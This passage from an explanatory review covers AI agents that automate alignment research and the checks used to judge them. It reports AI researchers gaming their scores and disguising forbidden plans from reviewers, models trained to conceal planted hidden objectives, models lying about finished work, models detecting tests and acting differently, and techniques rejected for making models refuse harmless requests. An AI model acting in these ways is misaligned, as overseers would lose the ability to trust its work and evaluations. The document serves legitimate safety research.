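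The study therefore supports the specific conclusion that AARs can reduce bad behaviour that benchmarks and automated audits already measure. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements persist after further training on other tasks. They also note that an AAR cannot work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and had each already published on at least one of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and for each of these the AARs' best technique beat the best human idea. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea closed 10 per cent of the gap and the AARs' best technique closed 67 per cent.

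The people could not see a score and revise their ideas, while the AARs tried about 150 techniques for each failure and kept the best. The highest of 150 noisy scores also tends to be partly luck. Using the geometric mean puts first attempts at a disadvantage, because an idea that helps on two benchmarks but slightly hurts a third scores zero. A researcher who could see the scores might have fixed that problem in an afternoon. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison.

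The AARs took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea, which suggests that much of their advantage came from feedback. In another experiment, AARs worked on improving the human ideas in 30 runs and chose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets of runs did about equally well, so the starting point seems to have mattered less than the chance to keep testing. AARs are also cheap to keep running, at about $4 an hour for the model, compared with $150 an hour for the human researchers.

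### Runs that broke the rules

AI monitors read the full record of all 1,601 attempts, including the AARs' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of them (2.4 per cent), which the researchers excluded. In 26 cases, an AAR resubmitted the same technique hoping for a luckier score, which one AAR called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, an AAR made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. A few attempts involved more than one kind of cheating.

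Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a technique that already worked. This is encouraging after the April study, but the 2.4 per cent includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Chen and colleagues add that these AARs were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that one that tried harder might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

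### Models that refused more

Fixing one behaviour could make another worse, so the researchers also ran two searches, each a week long, in which 12 AARs had to improve ten safety measures at once. The researchers used larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, scored them with Petri, and rejected any that refused harmless requests more often than the original model did.

With the smaller model, the best technique that passed every check scored 21.6 on a scale of 0 to 100. Another scored 48.0 but was rejected because it made the model refuse too many requests. Of the 73 rejections in that search, 69 involved this fault. Without the check for it, the search would have favored a much less helpful model.

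In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5, the slightly less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65 per cent of the gap in the audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But the same audit guided the search and produced the final score, while the released model had not been trained to do well on that audit alone.

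### Techniques people can still follow

Most of the techniques in the August study were close to published work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of them trained the model on its own better answers, as earlier work had done. For deception, the best human idea and the best AAR technique both centred on training the model to give the same answer with or without pressure. The AAR added pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one, so that the model would learn to correct only the false statements. An experienced researcher could have thought of this, and the AARs contributed by trying about 150 variations in two days.

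When Chen and colleagues accepted only techniques that another model judged surprising, the AARs produced less familiar ones that scored as well or better on the benchmarks. In the Petri audits, the surprising technique did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. Unfamiliar techniques therefore need at least as much testing as familiar ones.

Wen and colleagues report that people can still understand what the AARs propose, and that checking an idea takes them far less time than coming up with it would. They don't expect this to last if developers reward AARs only for results, because nothing would then steer the search toward ideas that people can follow. They suggest adding "legibility training", which would teach AARs to make their work understandable, but they have not tried it.

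A readable explanation is useful only if it describes what the code does. Bastounis and colleagues found that a written proof and its Lean version can differ without anyone noticing, and so could an AAR's paper and its code. To guard against this, the August study checked each paper against the code, although an AI model did the checking. The papers also became more complex as each search went on, so people had more to read for the later techniques.

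### Evidence since August

Both teams have released their code, but as of early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of either study. Newer work is relevant to two of the questions the studies raise.

One question is whether selecting agents by their scores makes them cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a search that repeatedly rewrote a research agent and kept versions that scored well. On 38 programming tasks of a kind not used in the selection, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55 per cent (about 21 tasks) for the first agent to 32 per cent (about 12) for a later one. Nobody knows which of the changes caused the drop, but it suggests that selecting for high scores doesn't always produce agents that cheat more.

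Wen and colleagues concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having ideas to designing good evaluations. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI agents could design the evaluations too. They had an agent build benchmarks for AI research and revise them over ten rounds. The benchmark it built without human help was too easy, and Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. When a person supplied detailed instructions and source material for a benchmark on judging replies to peer reviewers, Claude Opus 5 scored 66. With similar help on a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, it still scored 84.

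There was only one unaided run, and the agent chose its own subject for it, so the subject may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues also built HackBench, a test in which agents try to find where reward hacking has occurred in a piece of work. Current agents did not do this well enough, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on AI monitors like those in the August study.

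## Checks that alignment research can borrow

The AAR studies evaluated alignment techniques mainly with benchmark scores and AI auditors. Other fields have stronger checks, and alignment researchers could use some of them if they could meet the requirements.

How useful these checks are depends on the kind of alignment research. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, separates work that experiments or formal methods can test from conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking about it. An experiment can test whether a training method reduces sycophancy, but not whether an argument about a far more capable system is right, at least until someone builds one. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the testable work because people have a good record of judging ordinary science, whereas their record in philosophy and futurism is much weaker.

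### Sampling a model's behaviour

AlphaDev's tests covered every possible ordering of the inputs, so they could settle whether a short sorting routine worked. Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt, because even a prompt of ten tokens (words or pieces of words), each from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰ forms. Researchers therefore have to test a sample of prompts and estimate how often the model fails.

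*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses a driverless car to show what a sample can establish. It concludes that a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. This is slightly generous, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test. Testers would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95 per cent sure that the car fails less than once per million miles.

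By the same arithmetic, 3,000 prompts without a failure would suggest a trained model fails on fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of that kind. With millions of users, that could still mean thousands of failures a day. The estimate also holds only while conditions stay the same. Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they get used to them. People who want a model to misbehave will look for prompts the testers did not try, as KataGo's opponents looked for unusual positions.

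### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, and propose an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable
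- a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, according to the world model

Suppose a robot shares a corridor with a person. In the world model, the robot moves at most 0.5 metres each second and the person at most 1 metre. The specification is that the robot must never touch the person while the robot is moving. A simple controller lets the robot move only if the gap between them is more than 1.5 metres. The gap can shrink by at most 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 metres in a second, so it never reaches zero while the robot moves.

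This proof covers every route the robot and the person could take. It requires only a limit on what the person can do, not a prediction of what they will do, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The proof also holds if an opaque neural network chooses where the robot goes, provided the controller can block its choices. But if the person starts to run, the world model is wrong and the robot may hit them, even though the proof contains no mistake.

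Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees need at least level 8, where testers know how much of the range of possibilities they have covered. On this scale, the benchmarks in the AAR studies would be at about level 2, a standard set of tests, and the automated Petri audits would be at about level 3 or 4.

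A proof of this kind would apply to a finished system, not to the technique that produced it. Developers could use a technique that nobody understood, as long as the proof held for the resulting system. They would need a new proof after each round of training, and a proof for one model would not show that the technique works on another.

### Whether anyone can write the specification

The main objection is that nobody can describe the world, or the behaviour people want, precisely enough. A speed limit was enough for the robot, but whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on a huge number of facts about the person receiving it, and people disagree about what counts as harm. A measurable proxy may match their judgement in ordinary cases but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models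 with formal guarantees as a research priority but describes them as challenging to construct.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss these difficulties at length and give several replies. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the real system will meet the specification with a probability of at least

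(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, the formula gives 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million, but only 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. People who use the formula can't claim more than their model supports, but they still have to justify the value of ε.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so accurate world models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside an AI system, in a form people cannot read or check. The researchers accept that accuracy and readability may conflict, especially in models of human behaviour.

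Their best reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly, so others can criticise them. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that anyone can write down enough of them for a general-purpose chatbot.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point about specifications, which most other approaches to AI safety also need, and suggest that AI systems could help to draft and criticise them. They would start with narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This approach might suit parts of prompt injection, one of the failures in the August AAR study. For example, a specification could forbid an agent to send files to any address the user has not approved. Deception is much harder to specify because it depends on what the model believes, and Dalrymple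 and colleagues say it is difficult to extract beliefs reliably from a black-box model.

### Proofs about AI software and small networks

By late 2026, AI systems had made it much cheaper to prove properties of ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs unusual inputs.

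EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs are limited to 239 places where a test can feed data into a library, and to inputs smaller than 64 MB. They show that the program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on a modelled processor and operating system. A library could meet these conditions and still give wrong answers, but random testing could never cover so many inputs.

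Other groups want to verify the software that runs AI models. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca says the company SF-Tensor is writing a formal description in Lean of the low-level language used by Nvidia's graphics processors, so that it can prove kernels correct. Requiring such proofs would have exposed the kernels from Sakana AI's system that skipped the computation they were supposed to do. The bibliography of *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) lists a British project, Keystone, for verifying the software that produces a model's responses.

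A different kind of proof shows which model produced a response. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then attach a cryptographic proof to each response. Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026) reports a speed of 110 tokens a second on one graphics processor for a model with 400 billion parameters. The proof does not show that the model behaves well, but if the model had passed an audit, users could confirm that they were getting that same model.

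Engineers can also prove some properties of neural networks that control machines. They often use a Lyapunov function, which gives each state of the machine a number that falls at every step until the machine reaches its target. For example, if a controller halves its error at every step, the square of the error falls to a quarter of its previous value, so the error cannot grow. For complicated systems, researchers can train a second network to act as the function and use a separate program to check that the number always falls, which makes the function a certificate, like Cole's factors.

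In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann calls such certificates a promising way to show that a network will keep a power grid stable when a direct proof may be infeasible. For a power grid, the function can use physical quantities, but it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for a chatbot's honesty.

### The Safeguarded AI programme changes direction

In 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to put these ideas into practice. The programme, initially directed by Dalrymple, aimed to use AI in critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build support for a rule that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

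ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled a competition to develop specialised AI systems for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities, and that he had expected to choose none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools for writing and checking proofs.

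ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that the agency also cancelled the next round of funding for applications to physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. Nora Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser. In her revised plan of May 2026, Ammann says timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme will end in late 2027. According to ARIA's undated *Funded projects* page, some of the theory projects have closed and cybersecurity funding is open on a rolling basis.

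Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start because engineers already know how to specify some of what they want. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. After the change of plan, the programme set up to attempt guaranteed safe AI will probably produce much more evidence about verified software than about alignment, though the change does not show that guaranteed safe AI is impossible.

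Dalrymple also argued that proof checkers give AI systems feedback that is hard to exploit, since a proof has to cover every case. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture shows that such feedback can still be exploited. Ammann points out that as more checking becomes automatic, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need better tools for reviewing them.

### Auditing games

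Researchers can run blind tests without a formal definition of good behaviour. In an auditing game, one team trains a flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without being told what it is. The first team can mark the answers because it planted the flaw.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams. The three teams that could study its weights (its trained parameters) and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not. With only four teams, other differences between them may also have affected the result.

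People cannot play the same game again once they have learned the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, used AI agents as investigators and built 56 models for them to examine. Between them, the models have 14 flaws, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

The researchers planted each flaw in four ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the flaw, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, either with examples of answers that revealed nothing or with both examples and a penalty for confessing.

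The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It examined each target 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. Another model decided whether any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Runs that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, and raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, and messages the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
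| Chat, and replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, and records of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat, and a method for pushing the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best results, a helper model wrote varied prompts for the investigator. Without the helper, the same tools worked no better than chat. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having that model write the user's messages worked well because it repeatedly produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a clue.

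Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and hidden the flaw. Averaged across the tools, the investigator found 51.3 per cent of flaws in the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent in the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every model had a planted flaw, so the scores do not measure how often the investigator would report a flaw in a model without one.

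Researchers could test an alignment technique by planting a flaw in a model, applying the technique, and giving auditors the treated and untreated models without saying which was which. The auditors would need to test for the flawed behaviour itself. In AuditBench, training the models not to confess made confessions much rarer, but the flaws remained. If a technique did the same, auditors who only asked the model about its flaws could wrongly conclude that the technique had removed them.

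### How planted flaws differ from CASP's proteins

The designers of an auditing game choose both the flaw and how to plant it, whereas CASP's organisers know the protein structures that competitors must predict but have no control over how the proteins fold. A method that does well in an auditing game may have learned to find traces of the kind of training used to plant the flaw, so it may not find flaws that arise in other ways. Similarly, AlphaFold's success on familiar drug targets was little evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar ones.

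Sheshadri and colleagues think the flaws they planted in models may be easier to find than natural ones. They added each flaw with a short, narrow round of training, which tends to change a small and recognisable part of what happens inside a model. A flaw that developed gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely. Nobody knows which of their 56 models best resembles a future AI system with a natural flaw, so the researchers advise testing on many kinds of model.

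CASP also uses new proteins in every round. Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and training data, which lets others repeat the comparison but also tune their tools to known answers. A lasting blind test for alignment would need someone to keep planting new flaws, preferably by new methods, and to keep them secret until the auditors finish.

### Access for outside researchers

AlphaChip's critics could not repeat Google's main comparison because they did not have Google's chip designs. Similarly, to compare alignment techniques fairly, outside researchers would need the model's weights from before and after training, the training data and code, the rejected attempts, and enough computing power to run rival techniques.

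They could already do much of this for the August AAR study, which used small open models. Retraining the ten winning models would take about five hours on one graphics processor, not counting the tests. They could not repeat the trial on the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 unless Anthropic gave them access.

Companies are reluctant to release the weights of their best models. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss ways around this, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. The topics included cryptographic proofs, repeating parts of a computation, and secure hardware that can run a test without revealing the model. These methods could let an outsider confirm that a company had run an agreed test, but they would not help if the test was poor.

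Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

The White House has a faster but voluntary timetable. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know the standards.

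The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the rules on AI. One is a lack of legal powers to access models, and another concerns the independent verification of safety claims.

An audit can establish whether a company did what it said. It is less likely to show whether another alignment technique would have worked better, unless the auditors can run the alternatives. Other researchers would still need access to repeat the comparison or find the auditors' mistakes.

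### Looking inside the trained model

Two models can improve on a benchmark for different reasons. For example, both might stop agreeing with users who are wrong, one because it learned to check what users say and the other because it learned to disagree more often. If the benchmark includes only mistaken users, the two will get the same score, but the second model will also contradict users who are right. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, might reveal the difference before anyone thinks to test for it.

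Researchers would compare the model's internal activity before and after training to find what had changed, then undo that change to see whether the improvement disappeared. They can already do parts of this. Sheshadri and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Julian Minder and colleagues, in which an AI agent compared a model's activity before and after a narrow round of training. The agent identified the subject of the training significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. But identifying what a model was trained on does not explain why it now behaves better.

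AuditBench gives more direct evidence of how useful interpretability tools are in practice. One such tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks a network's activity into features that people can often name. Another, the activation oracle, is a model trained to describe that activity in words. The tools raised the investigator's success rate on the easiest group of models from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models that had been penalised for confessing.

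One of the easier models was biased against AI regulation. Using ordinary chat, the investigator found this bias in one of 16 runs. Sparse autoencoders raised the count to eight by pointing to features about regulation and criticism of government, and activation oracles raised it to 14. But two of the prompt-only tools reached 15, so the investigator did not need to look inside the model to find the bias.

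The investigator also missed good clues. For the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder identified features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, but did not test whether the model was faking its answers. The method for pushing models towards honesty often made them report faults they did not have.

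A more capable investigator might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve. Their experiment also measured whether tools help find a flaw, which is easier than explaining how a technique removed one. For now, researchers can therefore use interpretability to choose what to test next, but they still have to run the test.

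| Check | What it requires | What alignment research can supply today |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A precise specification, a sound world model and a trusted checker | Proofs about surrounding software and some small controllers, but no general specification of good behaviour |
| Testing and measurement | Prompts that represent real use, and a reliable way to judge responses | Many benchmarks and automated audits, which cover only a sample of behaviour |
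| Blind test | Hidden flaws and auditors who do not know them | Auditing games with planted flaws, which may be easier to find than natural ones |
| Independent comparison | Models, data, code, computing power and rival techniques | Good access for small open models, but little for the largest private ones |
| Explanation | A cause inside the model that researchers can change to test its effect | Useful clues about some models, but no dependable account of why a technique works |

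## Where alignment differs from proofs, proteins and chips

Alignment researchers could run all of these checks on a model and still have to decide what the results mean for how it will behave in use. Bowkis and colleagues argue that research done by AI agents could badly mislead people at this step, even if people review it carefully. They assume that the agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal), so their argument doesn't depend on sabotage.

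### From test results to a safety verdict

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps researchers align the next one. Before deploying a new generation, people need an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents are not scheming. Those agents then help assess their successors, so a mistake in one assessment can affect all later ones.

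Nobody can measure the alignment of a very powerful system directly, because that would mean putting it where it could do serious harm and seeing what it did. Researchers have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, signals from inside the network and experiments on weaker models. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a claim that a model is "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests someone built. Anthropic likewise called audits such as Petri only proxies for real-world misalignment when it announced the August AAR study. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still misalign a model, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

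Someone then has to judge what the proxies show. Bowkis and colleagues call this a fuzzy task because it has no clear criterion of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. On others, people make systematic mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the luminiferous aether. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905. An AI agent trained on human judgements of this kind would learn the same mistakes.

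People make these mistakes in their own research too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI agent's mistakes to be harder to spot. One reason is that training rewards work that reviewers approve of. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and reviewers notice 90. If training removes only those 90, reviewers will find no mistakes, although ten remain. Agents may also make mistakes that a person would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. And agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry.

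Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models make many errors on hard tasks. Given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29 per cent of samples. Researchers caught these cases, which therefore show that bad work is common but not that reviewers would miss it.

The argument's last step is that alignment researchers may not be able to correct a wrong verdict. Physicists could believe in the aether for decades without doing much harm, and Lean's developers quickly fixed the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. If people wrongly cleared a powerful AI system that had a hidden goal, it could cause a catastrophe before they discovered the mistake, so Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the judgement has to be right the first time. The argument is much more persuasive for future systems than for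 present ones. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, and a developer can usually retrain or withdraw a chatbot that misbehaves.

### Ten tests with a shared blind spot

An overall assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming. Together the papers look convincing, but they might all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and an error in that theory would undermine all ten.

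Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each of ten tests misses a certain flaw 20 per cent of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now add a 5 per cent chance that the tests share a blind spot which makes every one of them miss the flaw. The chance that all ten miss it becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.05

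or about one in 20. Further tests of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of tests | All miss the flaw, if independent | All miss the flaw, with a 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00001% |

The possible blind spot changes the safety verdict just as sharply. Suppose researchers initially put the chance that the model has the flaw at 10 per cent, and the tests never raise a false alarm. After all ten tests find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about one in 88 million if the tests are independent, but only to about one in 180 with the possible blind spot.

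One test of a different kind would help more than ten more of the same kind. If it missed the flaw 20 per cent of the time whether or not the others had a blind spot, it would cut the joint miss rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. But it is hard to know whether a new test really is different. Human reviewers share biases, a whole field can share an assumption, and AI agents may share weights and training data. In the August AAR study, for example, Claude models proposed the techniques, reviewed the code and judged the audits.

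Bowkis and colleagues add that these links can be hard to map. Papers can be dependent as a group even when no two of them depend on each other, and a new ability in the next model could undermine many papers at once. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust its choice.

### Models that recognise tests

An antenna radiates the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. KataGo's weakness was also present in every game, though few opponents found it. But a language model can often detect that a conversation is a test, and if it behaves differently as a result, a good score may not predict how it will behave with real users.

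In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model questions such as whether the exchange seemed meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. Given one test and one real conversation, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 per cent of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. In 2025, using a different collection of conversations, Joe Needham and colleagues reported figures of up to 83 per cent overall and 95 per cent for tasks in which the model works as an agent.

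These figures measure what models can do when asked directly, which is probably more than they do unprompted. The figures also depend on who wrote the conversations. All the models tended to rate conversations written by Claude as more natural than others, which can change the models' ranking.

Other researchers measure how often models bring up being tested without being asked. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that the rate rose from 1–2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6 per cent in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". But the rate varies greatly between tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, ran an experiment, cited by Li and colleagues, in which Sonnet 3.7 reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs. Newer models don't always have higher rates.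 Forkast, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 mentioned being in an alignment test in 16 per cent of Apollo's samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. This fall is only partly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Anthropic therefore also looks inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit and a judge scores the evidence, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, by the blogger cheema (2026). In 43 per cent of audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked awareness of the test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, so readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

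What matters most is how awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they added it, which suggests that ordinary tests make those models look safer than they are.

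Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. They compared how six models working as agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose changed the rate in opposite directions. The gap between test and real behavior was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. A test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is.

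Claude Fable 5.2 came out a few days later and may be an exception to the finding that a bare announcement changes little. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which models often cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. Peralice ran this quick experiment on a single task and calls the result tentative. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen identify.

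*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a user's conversation with an earlier model, cuts it off after one of the user's messages and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then counts the replies that show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these replays as in real use, and much less often than in traditional tests.

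The method also produces forecasts that researchers can check after release. Williams and colleagues fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real figures, much as CASP's competitors do, but made those for earlier releases after the fact. When the rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases out of 13. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right in seven.

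The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they were about as accurate overall as assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. One forecast based on the replays was that a form of reward hacking called "calculator hacking" would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the replay system and the real one, which they think engineers can probably reduce.

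Replays represent only what people already use models for. They are unlikely to include the rare situation in which a scheming model could gain something important, and a company that gives a new model more authority has no old conversations showing how the model will use that authority. Replays therefore improve the evidence about everyday misbehaviour much more than the evidence about the catastrophes that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

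### Whether judging is easier than producing

Cole's factors were far easier to check than to find. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed relying on the same advantage in alignment research by having AI systems produce the research and people judge it. He argued that if judging were no easier than producing, people would be in serious trouble anyway, because they could not convince one another to adopt even a good idea from a person.

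The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that, of all the possible ten-page documents that would look to a reviewer like good alignment proposals, only a tiny fraction would work. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ documents look promising and 2¹⁰⁰ of them work. A promising document picked at random would then have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, of working. Selecting harder for documents that look promising would not improve the odds. On this view, a system trained to impress reviewers will usually produce a proposal that impresses them but doesn't work.

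Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, objected that the argument would apply equally to documents written by people, and would wrongly imply that almost all of their promising ideas are worthless. The argument also gives the same answer however good the reviewers are, which he took as a sign that it leaves out what matters. He agreed that in a short evaluation, it is easier for a writer to fool a reviewer than to do good work, but he thought this quickly reverses when the evaluation is long and well-informed critics can point out flaws.

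Wentworth answered the comparison with people by arguing that people know something about how they reached their own ideas, so they can trust the process as well as the result. If they explain their thinking well, others can trust it too. But an AI system may reach its ideas in a very different way and give an explanation that only looks like human reasoning.

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that even honest work is easy to judge. He guessed that designing the encryption standard AES took perhaps a tenth as much effort as learning what makes a cipher secure, and there is still no proof that AES is secure. Christiano nevertheless thought that recognising a good cipher is clearly easier than inventing one. Both can be right, because judging a single cipher may take little effort once a field has spent decades learning how. Alignment is a young field, and its researchers still disagree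 about which existing work is good.

Leike accepted part of the objection. He thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably reject every bad proposal, and agreed that this would eventually become very difficult. He made the more modest claim that, with AI help, people could judge proposals better than they could produce them.

### Judging the output or the process

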